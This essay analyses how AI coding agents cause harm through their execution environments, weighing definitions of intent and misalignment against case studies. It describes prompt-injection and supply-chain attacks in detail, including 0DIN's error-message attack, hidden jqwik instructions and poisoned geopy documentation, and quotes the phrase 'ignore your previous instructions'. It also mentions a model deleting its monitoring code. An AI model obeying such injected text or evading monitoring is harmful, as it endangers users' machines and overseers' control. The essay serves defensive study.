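# Separating an AI agent's intentions from the harms its execution environment can cause

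## Agents, execution environments and third-party code

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps. Given a task, it can open files, run programs, search the web and send messages until the task is done. Strangers wrote most of the programs it runs, and a user or an administrator decided, sometimes carelessly, which files and accounts it can reach. An agent can therefore cause harm even when the model did not aim to. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) cites reports of coding agents that deleted production databases or tried to wipe their users' machines. It lists several origins for such misbehaviour: error, bad dispositions in the model, instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, and tools that behave differently from their descriptions.

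The right fix for such a harm depends on how much of it came from the agent and how much from its environment. Retraining the model does not fix the problem if a badly configured machine was responsible, and restricting the machine leaves the cause in place if the model intended the harm.

### What an agent consists of

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot open a file. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model, and the training shapes its knowledge and how it tends to behave.

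The software that connects the model to a computer is called the harness. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for coding agents, describes it as running in a loop. The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the available material, the session history and a list of tools for reading files, editing files, running commands and calling outside services. The model responds with a proposed action. The harness either blocks the action or carries it out and returns the result for the next round. So when an agent deletes a file, the model requests the deletion and the harness performs it.

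Definitions of "harness" vary. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) count everything except the model as harness, while Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses the term only for the instructions and guardrails and lists tools and environment separately. For attributing harm, a definition between the two is most useful, in which the harness is the software that passes the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. It may come from the model's developer, as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do, or from a third party.

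Harnesses differ greatly in what they prevent. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven. The smallest, about a hundred lines long, gives the model a single tool for running commands and has no safeguards beyond limits on cost and number of steps. Codex combines written policy rules, a second model that reviews requests, and isolation by the operating system. OpenCode's editing tool is described to the model as failing unless the model has first read the file, but the source code contains no such check. A model can ignore an instruction in its input, and only code in the harness or the operating system can enforce it. None of the eleven harnesses instructs its model to refuse harmful requests, which their vendors leave to whoever trained the model.

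The execution environment is everything the agent's actions run in or touch, including the machine, its files, the network, installed packages and outside services. The operator is whoever sets the agent up and decides what it may access. The user is the person who gives the agent its task. On a private laptop the operator and user are usually the same person, but in a company they are often different people who have never spoken to each other.

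Execution environments contain credentials: passwords, keys and tokens, which are strings of characters that let whoever holds them use an account. A copy works as well as the original. Programs commonly find credentials in files or in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to each program it starts. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a coding harness as a process that acts under the operator's identity and inherits the operator's access to files, credentials and the network. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning power that a program has merely because of where it runs.

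*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), which lists its privileges separately from its model, tools and environment. A small experiment in the paper supports this separation. Goel ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ten times in an environment whose variables contained secrets, and the secrets leaked in every run. He then removed the secrets and ran the agent ten more times with the same model. Nothing leaked, and the agent still finished its task every time. The experiment covered only one artificial scenario, so the leak rates are weak evidence about agents in general.

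### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes OpenAI's version, in which the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions and applies the same restrictions to every program the command starts. By default, a Codex command can read files almost anywhere on the machine, but it can write only inside the project folder and cannot use the internet. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code has much the same file-access defaults.

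Such a sandbox protects the user's files from damage, but commands can still read nearly the whole disk, including the user's keys. The network restriction therefore has to stop them from sending those keys to an attacker. OpenAI's first attempt at that restriction on Windows used settings that sent ordinary network traffic to a dead address. Wiesen rejected it because any program that opened its own connection could bypass it, including well-meant programs that ignored the settings. The present design runs commands under a separate user account and blocks that account's network access with a firewall.

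The harness can also stop and ask the user to approve a command that needs to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, gives a reason for having enforced limits: "You aren't just trusting the agent's intentions". Approval relies instead on the user's judgement, and the user may know no more than the agent does. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code without the sandbox, a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

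### Running code and reading it

Third-party code is code written by someone other than the agent, its user or its developer. Much of it comes in packages, which are bundles of code published for others to reuse. Package managers, such as pip for Python and npm for JavaScript, download these packages from public indexes.

Some packages contain an install script, which is code that the package manager runs during installation, for instance to build parts of the package for the user's machine. PyPA's *Secure installs*, the official guidance for pip, states that pip by default "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". This code is often in a file named setup.py. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains that this file is an ordinary program that runs with the user's permissions and can read the user's keys. The handbook cites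 a count by Christopher Ariza in which 454 of the top 1,000 packages on Python's public index still include a setup.py file. Some packages come ready-built in a format called a wheel. Installing a wheel runs no such script, but the package's code still runs later, when a program loads it.

JavaScript used to carry the same risk by default. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), since July 2026 npm has run install scripts only for packages that the user has explicitly allowed. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because GitHub acknowledges that several popular packages rely on their scripts, and npm provides a command that approves all waiting scripts at once. Two agents with the same model and habits can therefore face quite different risks, depending on the language of the project they are working on.

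When an agent reads a file, the contents enter the model's input and can affect the world only through what the model then requests. Running the file makes the processor carry out its instructions directly, even if the contents never enter the model's input. For example, a line of code that sends a password to a stranger does nothing while the model reads it, but after the line has run, the model can't prevent the disclosure by recognising that the code is harmful.

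Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that searches an inbox and finds an email containing the words "ignore your previous instructions", followed by a request to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that the text comes from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. The attack is possible because the model receives both the user's wishes and the stranger's email as text. Crude versions now fail more often than they used to, and attackers have turned to methods closer to fraud. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email, disguised as routine correspondence about a restructuring, that succeeded against ChatGPT in half of the tests.

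Prompt injection works only if the model acts on it, and the model may refuse. Once an installation has begun, a harmful install script runs without any further decision by the model. An attacker can try either route, and *HarnessSecurity-Bench* groups the entry points by what the attacker controls: the project's files, the agent's instructions and add-on skills, its tools, its stored knowledge, the outside services it depends on, or the user's input.

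### A stolen key

In this hypothetical case, a programmer named Dana wants to try an open-source invoicing project she has copied onto her laptop. Her coding agent works in a sandbox with the usual settings: commands can read most of the disk, write in the project folder, and use the network only with her approval. A file in her home folder holds an access key to her employer's cloud storage. The project depends on a Python package, *ledgerparse*. The package's author is honest, but last week an attacker got into the author's account and published a new version with a few extra lines in setup.py.

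| What happens | Who acts | What the model has in its input | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana types: "Set this project up so I can run it." | Dana | Her request, the harness's instructions, the list of tools | The key in her home folder |
| 2. The agent opens the project's README, the file with the set-up instructions. | Model and harness | The whole README, including the line "pip install ledgerparse" | The attacker's lines in the package |
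| 3. The agent requests that command. The harness asks Dana for network access, and she agrees. | Model, harness, Dana | Its own request | The package's contents, which Dana has not seen either |
| 4. pip downloads the package and runs setup.py. The script copies the key to the attacker's server. | pip, running the attacker's code | Nothing new: the model is waiting for a result | The whole theft |
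| 5. pip finishes, and the harness returns its output. | pip and harness | A message that the installation succeeded | The attacker trying out the key |
| 6. The agent reports that the project is ready. | Model | The record of steps 1 to 5, as far as it reached the model | That the key is gone |

The theft happens entirely within the fourth step, while the model is idle. The transcript, the record of the agent's inputs, requests and results, looks exactly like that of a harmless installation. According to npm's *Config*, even a script that the user has allowed does not by default share its output with npm's main process. Joos and Pradel built a test case with the same structure, in which a tool checked whether a proposed code change was well formed but also silently deleted a system file that holds group passwords. Two of the defences they tried, which judge an agent by its transcript, let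 the call through. Another avoided the attack only because it refused 31 of 39 harmless tool calls, so the agent never reached the harmful one.

Dana's agent did not see the attacker's lines because it did not look for them. It could have fetched the archive as a plain file and read setup.py before running anything, though whether it should have is debatable.

### Three questions about the key

As the story is told, the agent meant to get an invoicing program running. The loss had several necessary causes: the attacker's lines, a key that any command could read, Dana's approval, and the agent's request to install. The attacker is plainly responsible for the theft. It is debatable whether the employer who issued the key, the vendor who chose the sandbox's defaults, or the developer who trained the model also bears some responsibility.

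Each of these questions needs its own answer. An agent that intended no harm may still have helped cause it, and helping to cause it does not by itself make the agent guilty. Small changes to the story show why.

Suppose the project's maintainers had warned in the README that the newest *ledgerparse* looked suspicious, and the agent had read the warning and installed that version anyway. The loss would happen in the same way, through the same script, key and server. But the agent would have been reckless, because it went ahead despite a sign of danger, and its developer would now have a reason to examine the model, which they did not have in the original case.

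In another version, the model knows what the package contains and requests it in order to leak the key. The transcript could still match the original word for word. But if Dana sets the environment to refuse network access, pip cannot download the package, so the script never runs and the key does not leak, even though the model's intention is the worst of any version.

The third answer can change without changing the other two. If the harness vendor had advertised a sandbox that hides key files, but a bug had left them readable, the agent's aim would be as innocent as in the first version, and the key would travel from the same file to the same server by the same route. But Dana's employer could now blame the vendor for breaking its promise.

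## What it means to say that an agent intended no harm

In the original story, Dana's agent meant no harm when it installed the package that stole her key. That could mean that the agent was trying to help her, that it did not know the key would leak, or that the leak was not part of its reason for acting. An agent can meet one of these conditions without meeting another, so anyone analyzing its safety has to choose which one to use.

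### Trying to help

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that an AI system is aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants. He later called this intent alignment, and on the podcast AXRP (2021) he described an intent-aligned system as "trying to do what we want it to do". The principal is the person whose wishes count, here Dana.

The definition covers an agent's motives but not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them is aligned in this sense, even if the employer prefers oranges. An intent-aligned agent may also misread an instruction or overlook a side effect. Dana's agent therefore easily qualifies as intent-aligned. Some alignment researchers dislike calling such an agent aligned, because a well-meaning agent with false beliefs can do great damage, and the label may make that damage seem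 less urgent.

In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020), Evan Hubinger treats good motives as one part of good behaviour. An agent is impact aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge bad or dangerous. It is capability robust if it pursues its objective well even in conditions unlike its training. Hubinger's definition of intent alignment is more technical than Christiano's. An agent is intent aligned if another agent that pursued the same objective without ever making a mistake would be impact aligned. The objective here is the one that an observer with unlimited data would infer from the agent's behaviour. Intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment.

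Dana's agent leaked a key, so with hindsight it was not impact aligned. If its objective was good, Hubinger's implication means that it must have lacked capability robustness. That conclusion is fair if a better agent would have read setup.py and noticed the attacker's lines. But if the attacker had hidden the theft so well that no amount of reading would have revealed it, the loss would still count as a shortcoming of the agent, because the scheme has no separate category for an unsound environment. An analyst can avoid this by judging actions only on the information available at the time, but then the agent counts as impact aligned even though it leaked the key.

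A reviewer of Hubinger's post considered the example of a well-meaning researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI, and could not say in what sense the researcher lacks capability robustness.

### Knowing about the harm

Google DeepMind's safety researchers draw the line by knowledge. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four areas of risk:

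- Misuse: a user deliberately has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any single one would not have prevented it.

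The areas can overlap, and Shah and colleagues do not present them as a complete list.

They define "knowingly" very broadly. Behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The model need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict it. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings that the system had no information about. Their example is an AI that tells a user a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

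The attacker's lines in *ledgerparse* are an extrinsic reason, so on this account the theft of Dana's key was a mistake. Shah and colleagues hold that misalignment is a property of the AI system, so an investigator can detect it for a given input by examining the model alone, whereas detecting a mistake requires examining the wider deployment. They leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper because they think ordinary safety engineering already makes mistakes unlikely to cause severe harm. By severe they mean harm to humanity at large, so it doesn't follow that mistakes on the scale of a stolen key are rare or minor.

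The version in which the agent had read a warning in the README is harder to classify. Part of the reason for the harm was then in the model's input, but the agent had learned only that there was a risk. It is not obvious whether an agent that knows harm is possible and goes ahead should count as knowing about the harm.

The definitions also differ on whose wishes count. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating alarming model behaviour, adopts the distinction between misalignment and mistakes but refers to the user's intent instead of the developer's. This makes no difference in Dana's case, since she and the developer both want her key to stay private. But if a criminal asks an agent to steal a key and it complies, the agent is intent aligned with the criminal, and Shah and colleagues would class the theft as misuse.

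### A formal test of intention

Two papers treat the third reading, that the leak played no part in why the agent acted, mathematically. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from a counterfactual. Roughly, someone who performs an action intends an outcome if they would not have performed the action had it made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this idea for AI systems. It says that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that action guaranteed to come with the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a woman waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them.

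The full definition uses a causal model of the situation as the agent believes it to be. The model contains the agent's decision, the chance factors, the outcomes and a utility, which is a number for how good the result is by the agent's own standards. A setting is one way the chance factors could turn out. A policy is a rule for what the agent does given what it observes. Let π be the policy the agent followed and π′ one that it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes an outcome O in a setting e if there is a set of outcomes Y that includes O, and for each member of Y a set of settings, with e among those for O, such that

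expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when Y is held, in those settings, at the values π would have produced,

and no smaller choice of outcomes or settings satisfies the inequality. The inequality expresses the idea that once the agent has Y, it has no further reason to prefer π. The requirement of smallness removes side effects. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity for several reasons and also ends up on a mailing list. Her reasons for giving belong in the set, but the newsletter does not.

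To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the alternative to installing the package is leaving it alone, and installation always takes Dana's agent 1 unit of effort.

| What the agent values | Installs | Does not install | Does not install, but the program runs anyway | Does not install, but the key leaks anyway | What it intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running program +10; has no idea the key could leak | 9 | 0 | 10 | Does not arise | The running program |
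| Running program +10; foresees the leak and counts it as −5 | 4 | 0 | 10 | −5 | The running program |
| Leaked key +10; indifferent to the program | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | The leak |
| Running program +5; leaked key +5 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Both |

In the top row, the agent intends the program to run, because if the program ran anyway, the agent would do at least as well by not installing (10 against 9). It does not intend the leak, because it does not believe that its choice affects the leak. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only those outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world. The bottom row shows why the definition needs sets of outcomes. The agent would still install if only the program or only the leak were guaranteed, but it would give up installing if both were, since together they are worth 10. It therefore intends both.

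The result also depends on which alternatives the analyst allows, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss at length. Suppose the analyst asks why the agent in the bottom row installed the newest version of *ledgerparse* instead of last month's. Either version would get the program running, so only the leak explains the choice.

Nobody can extract a utility function from a language model, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition of intention. An observer changes the situation so that the outcome already holds, then checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that this definition agrees with the original one if the agent meets two conditions. The agent must always choose what is best for its goals, however the situation changes, and it must keep its original policy only when that policy does strictly better than the alternative. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far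 language models meet these conditions.

Dana's agent shows one way the behavioural version can mislead. A malicious agent that learns her key is already public loses its reason to install the package, but an honest agent may also change course and stop to warn her. Ward and colleagues met a similar problem when they asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive. It translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Taken naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may have failed to recognise the material until the user named it, or that naming it shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

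### Between malice and innocence

Criminal law has long distinguished degrees of guilt. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) gives the usual order, in which intentional harm is worst, followed by harm done with knowledge, with recklessness and with negligence. Someone intends a harm if causing it is their purpose, and acts with knowledge if they are practically certain it will follow, whether or not they want it. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which concerns companies that rely on AI, describes recklessness as the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligence as a failure to maintain a reasonable standard of care. A person can be negligent without noticing any risk.

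Each of the four grades fits some version of Dana's story. An agent that installs *ledgerparse* to leak the key acts with purpose. An agent that wants only the invoicing program, but has read the script and understands that it steals keys, acts with knowledge. An agent that saw the warning in the README and installed the package anyway is reckless. In the original version, the agent is at worst negligent, depending on whether a careful agent would have read setup.py first.

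Of these grades, negligence is the easiest to establish from behaviour alone, because it requires only a standard of care and a record of what the agent did. Recklessness requires evidence that the agent registered the danger. A transcript can show that the model's input contained a warning, and perhaps that the model mentioned it, but the model may still have given the warning no weight. Purpose and knowledge are harder still to establish, because an agent that wants the leak and one that merely foresees it can leave the same transcript.

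In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) came close to grading agents in this way. They gave agents harmless tasks to do with 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. A skill is a bundle of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Even the safest combinations of model and harness took the unsafe action in about 17% of cases. Liu and colleagues sorted the unsafe runs into "unaware risky execution" and "aware but still executes", which closely resemble negligence and recklessness. However, they count an agent as aware only if it tells the user about the risk. A model that noticed the danger and kept quiet is therefore classed as unaware, although it may be more at fault. The aware group also includes agents that warned the user only after producing the unsafe result, and some of these may not have understood the risk when they acted.

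*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, proposes to infer intent from what a system's designers built it to optimise. This is useful evidence of the designers' intent, but a trained model may pursue something else. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. By the behavioural test, it had never intended to get the coin, even though its designers had rewarded it for doing so.

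An agent acting at random may also sometimes look as if it were pursuing a goal, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out. The paper proposes calculating probabilities from the agent's whole policy before calling its behaviour intentional. The grades can therefore be based on behaviour if they draw on many altered versions of the situation, as experiments on intention do. A single transcript will usually support a finding of negligence and sometimes one of recklessness, but rarely a more serious finding.

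### Cases that divide the definitions

An agent that never checks what it installs can be sincere in trying to help, and it does not intend the thefts that result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a separate measure, the degree of blameworthiness, that covers this case. It compares what the agent did with an alternative:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

Here δ is how much more probable the harm was under the actual choice than under the alternative, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The analyst sets N higher to make cost less of an excuse. If the alternative costs no more than the actual choice, the extra cost is zero. The probabilities need not be the agent's own. For example, if a doctor believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge him by the probabilities he should have had.

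Suppose reading setup.py would certainly have exposed the theft, its cost is 1, and N is 10. If the README warning should have led the agent to put the chance of theft at 0.3, its blameworthiness relative to reading the file is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. Without the warning, a reasonable estimate might be one in ten thousand, and its blameworthiness would be close to zero. If we instead used the agent's own unfounded certainty that packages are safe, its blameworthiness would be zero in both cases, so the result depends heavily on which probabilities we use.

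Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the same agent gets a mixed result. The package's contents are extrinsic, but the habit of installing without looking is in the model, and training that rewarded speed may have put it there. If the developer would not endorse the habit, it is arguably misalignment, even though the particular theft was a mistake.

The accounts disagree more sharply about convenient false beliefs. Shah and colleagues imagine a share-trading AI whose training rewards profit but punishes the AI when it is caught trading on inside information. Such training may select for a model that "honestly believes" its frauds are legitimate. They class this as misalignment, because the flaw comes from the training. Ward and colleagues hold that false beliefs limit what an agent intends. In an example they take from a philosopher, a man driving to murder his uncle loses control of his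 car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man did not intend this killing, because he had no idea who was in the road.

For risk analysis, Shah and colleagues have the stronger position. The driver's error was a coincidence, so we can infer little from it about what he will believe tomorrow. The trading model's error persists because it is profitable, so it will probably return wherever the truth would reduce profits. Wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of knowledge, is a related idea in law, although a model shaped by training need not have avoided anything deliberately. A practical way to tell an honest error from a convenient one is to show the agent plain evidence against the belief and see whether it changes its mind.

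An agent that obeys injected text may still be trying to serve its user. Suppose the README tells coding agents to upload Dana's key to a certain address so that the package can verify her licence, and her agent does so. It intends the upload as a means of getting the program running. Ward and colleagues count such intermediate steps as intended, so a robot sent to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans. But the agent believes the address belongs to a licence server, so it does not intend to give the key to a thief. It is still trying to do what Dana wants but is wrong about what that requires. If the text instead led the agent to drop Dana's request and work for the text's author, the agent would no longer be intent aligned with her. The case also fits poorly into the category of misuse, which requires a user who wants the harm, because Dana does not want her key stolen.

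The agent in the second row of the table foresees the leak and accepts it so that the program will run. Ward and colleagues say that their definition covers only direct intent, in which the agent wants the outcome. In one of their examples, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy a neighbour's car. Under this definition, he does not intend to destroy the car. Many people would find this a poor defence, and the law's notion of indirect intent includes side effects that are almost certain. Shah and colleagues would call the agent misaligned, since it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. An agent may therefore have intended no harm, in the strictest sense, even though nobody should trust it with a key. A finding meant to clear the model has to rule out knowledge and recklessness as well as purpose.

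### Whether a model can intend anything

A sceptic will object that a language model has no intentions. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments and regard its actions as its own. He argues that this requires intrinsic intentionality, meaning thoughts that are about something for the thinker itself. A thermometer that shows 22°C has only derived intentionality, because the reading is about the temperature only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. They calculate probabilities for the next piece of text and draw one at random, which in his view makes the output unpredictable but doesn't make it a choice. He thinks models that write out their reasoning first are only repeating this process.

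Others reach similar conclusions by studying language. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a very slight intention, merely to take part in a language community, may be enough for a speaker's words to refer to things. They had no clear argument that models can have even this intention, and saw none that models cannot. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) disputes their suggestion, arguing that speakers often need more specific intentions, for instance to settle what an ambiguous word means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models really have the intentionality people attribute to them, and adds that even if a model's words refer to things, it does not follow that the model means anything by them.

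These arguments are mainly about blame. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions, but a safety engineer can accept that and still need to know what the model will do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that deletes code meant to monitor it. If the model was confused, and was perhaps trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough, but if it was trying to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter. The two models would respond differently to the filter whether or not either has an inner life.

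On this view, an intention is a disposition to act, so the post treats motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many situations. Philosophers call this approach the intentional stance. Keshet denies that it establishes genuine agency, but predicting behaviour does not require genuine agency. The law may not require it either. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, who argue that courts can ascribe intentions to AI agents that have none, or hold them to objective standards of conduct.

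The dispositional reply works only to the extent that a model's behaviour follows a pattern. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* acknowledges that a model may be "split-brained", with one part of its computation driving an action while another part represents it as wrong. The model's behaviour in one situation may then predict its behaviour in the next poorly. The question of what such a model intended may have no answer, and an investigator can only identify the conditions under which the harmful action occurs.

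## How a well-intentioned agent comes to run harmful code

It is usually easier to establish what an agent could have known than what it intended. The files it read or could have opened often survive an incident, and an investigator can search them for signs of danger. If Dana's agent had no practical way to discover the attacker's lines, the theft of her key reveals little about how the agent handles danger. The theft reveals more in the version where the agent had read a warning.

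Leaving aside agents whose operators misinform them about where they are running, the cases fall into three groups. In the first, nothing the agent would normally read for its task hints at the danger. In the second, evidence of the danger is available, but the agent overlooks it. In the third, the agent acts on text that someone wrote to steer it. Some of the cases below fit more than one group.

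### No visible sign

Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt on their websites, which presents their documentation in a form that AI agents can read easily. For a software product, it often includes the installation commands. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported a study of 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies (the largest in the United States by revenue) and big technology firms. The researchers found 8,265 files written for agents. Of these, 120 files, each on a different site, referred to packages or domains that nobody had registered, which amounts to about one site in fifty.

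Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, names the researcher as Alon Hertz and counts 227 install commands in the 120 files. The mistakes arose because companies had renamed or abandoned packages and writers had made copying errors. A language model may also have written some of the documentation and invented a name. On a public package index, an unused name goes to whoever registers it first, so a stranger could decide what those commands installed.

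Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages under them that only contacted him when installed and recorded which program had started the installation. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Heaton reports that the programs were the coding agents Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* attributes the work to a firm called Pandex and gives slightly different figures, with 8,565 files, 237 bad references and a first contact after four minutes.

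The study shows that agents inside large companies do install such packages. It is weaker evidence about how readily they do so, because an agent that became suspicious and declined would not appear in Hertz's records. The name of the program that started an installation also doesn't show whether a person had approved it.

Most llms.txt files also go unread. Ahrefs, which sells web-traffic tools, reports in *We Analyzed 137K Sites* that 28% of the sites had an llms.txt file and that 97% of those files received no visits in May 2026. The remaining files, roughly 1,150, were fetched at least once. Named AI tools made about a fifth of the fetches, and Claude Code ranked second among them. The danger is therefore concentrated in the few files that get read, though the file for a large software company's documentation is more likely than most to be one of them.

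An agent that followed one of these commands had found it on the website of the company whose product it wanted. By the time it ran the command, the package existed and installed without an error. Checking the package index might have shown that the package was only days old and that its owner had no evident connection with the company, but nothing in the documentation gave the agent a reason to check. Hertz's packages were harmless, but Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers also found one case where someone had already used the trick to distribute malware.

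Agent skills can pass on the same mistake. Aikido's *Agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* describes how a security researcher found publicly shared skills containing a command that called a non-existent package. A language model had apparently made up a plausible name, and the skill spread as people copied it between projects, none of them prominent. The researcher registered the name before anyone else did, and nobody was harmed.

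If an attacker had claimed the package first, every copy of the skill would have become dangerous at once, even though its text hadn't changed. A user who reviewed the skill the day he copied it would have found no malicious code. At most, he would have noticed a command pointing to a package that didn't exist, which looks more like a typo than a threat. A review covers only the skill's own text, but the skill's effects also depend on outside packages whose ownership can change later.

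In a case from autumn 2026, the model had even less to do with the harm. Arghire (2026) reported in November, in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, that an attacker had published a malicious Claude Code extension on the online marketplace for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The extension collected information about the user's machine and tried to open a connection that would let an outsider in. Developers normally choose and install an extension before giving the agent any task, and it then runs whatever the model does, so testing the model would not reveal this attack and retraining it would not help.

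### Signs that the agent missed

0DIN is a Mozilla programme that pays people who report security flaws in AI systems. Its researchers built a software project that contained no malicious code and showed that Claude Code could still let an attacker into the user's machine while setting up the project. *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, dates the demonstration to 27 June 2026.

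According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories*, the attack depends on an error during installation. When the user asks Claude Code to get the project running, the program stops with an error message that names a set-up command as the fix. Claude Code runs that command, which starts a script that fetches another command from outside the project and executes it. This gives the attacker remote control of the machine. 0DIN's *Clone this repo and I own your machine* stresses that Claude Code never chose to open a connection to an attacker, but "decided to fix an error."

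The formal test of intention supports them, because it implies that Claude Code intended to get the program working. Claude Code would have had no reason to run the set-up command if the program had already been working, and it did not know that the command would let anyone in.

In the attack described in The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification*, an agent could have known that it was about to run unknown code, even though it could not have known what the code would do. The script that fetched the final command was in the project, and anyone who read it could see that it would execute whatever it received. The article describes the malicious code as invisible to security scanners, human reviewers and the agent because it is never in the project's files, which is true of the final command but not of the script.

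Downloading and running code is weak evidence of an attack, because legitimate software often does it. Many projects ask users to download a script from a website and run it immediately, and pip routinely runs strangers' code. An agent that treated every such step as an attack would be of little use. In 0DIN's demonstration, however, the script took its command from a record in the domain name system, which computers mainly use to look up internet addresses. A set-up script rarely has a good reason to keep its instructions there, so that detail should have made a careful reader stop.

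Claude Code did not stop, most likely because the whole sequence resembled ordinary troubleshooting. A program fails, its error message suggests a remedy, and the user or agent tries it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, likewise describes the attack as exploiting the agent's attempt to be helpful. 0DIN's researchers built the project themselves, so their demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how many agents would be fooled in practice.

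SecurityWeek and the OECD both describe the attack as a form of prompt injection. The label is reasonable because the attacker wrote the error message for the agent to act on. But the message would have looked the same to a human developer, who might well have followed it too. The agent's main failing was that it did not consider what the script would do.

### Text that redirects the agent

jqwik is a library that programmers use to test software written in Java. In 2026 its maintainer added a message to it that told AI coding agents to delete the user's jqwik tests and code. He was apparently fed up with people who let AI write their programs. The unsigned blog post *Your AI agent reads untrusted code for a living* explains that the message contained control characters that hid it from a person watching the screen, while an agent that captured the program's raw output received it in full.

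The usual advice to check where a package comes from would not have helped, since this was a genuine release from the maintainer. But jqwik contained no code that deleted anything, so its message could do damage only if a model chose to act on it. The outcome therefore depended much more on the model than in the Cursor case. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social consequences of AI, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. An agent that obeyed had either put the maintainer's wishes above its user's or failed to notice that they conflicted.

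The institute published a subtler attack in July 2026 under the name *Friendly Fire*. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf wanted to know what would happen if someone used a coding agent to check untrusted software for security problems, a use that both Anthropic and OpenAI advertise. They tested these combinations:

| Agent | Models | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 (high effort) | "Auto-mode": a classifier lets commands run if it judges them safe and refers the others to the user |
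| Codex | GPT-5.5 | "Auto-review": a classifier decides on requests that would otherwise wait for a person |

Both agents ran on Linux without plugins or special configuration. The vendors offer these settings as a safer alternative to letting the agent act without restrictions, and they suit long tasks during which nobody wants to approve each command.

Milanov and Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up geographical locations, and added a disguised malicious program. They also added a short passage to the documentation recommending a security check that in fact started the program. They asked each agent to test the library's security. The agents read the documentation, examined the program, judged it safe and ran it without asking the user. This let the attacker execute commands on the machine.

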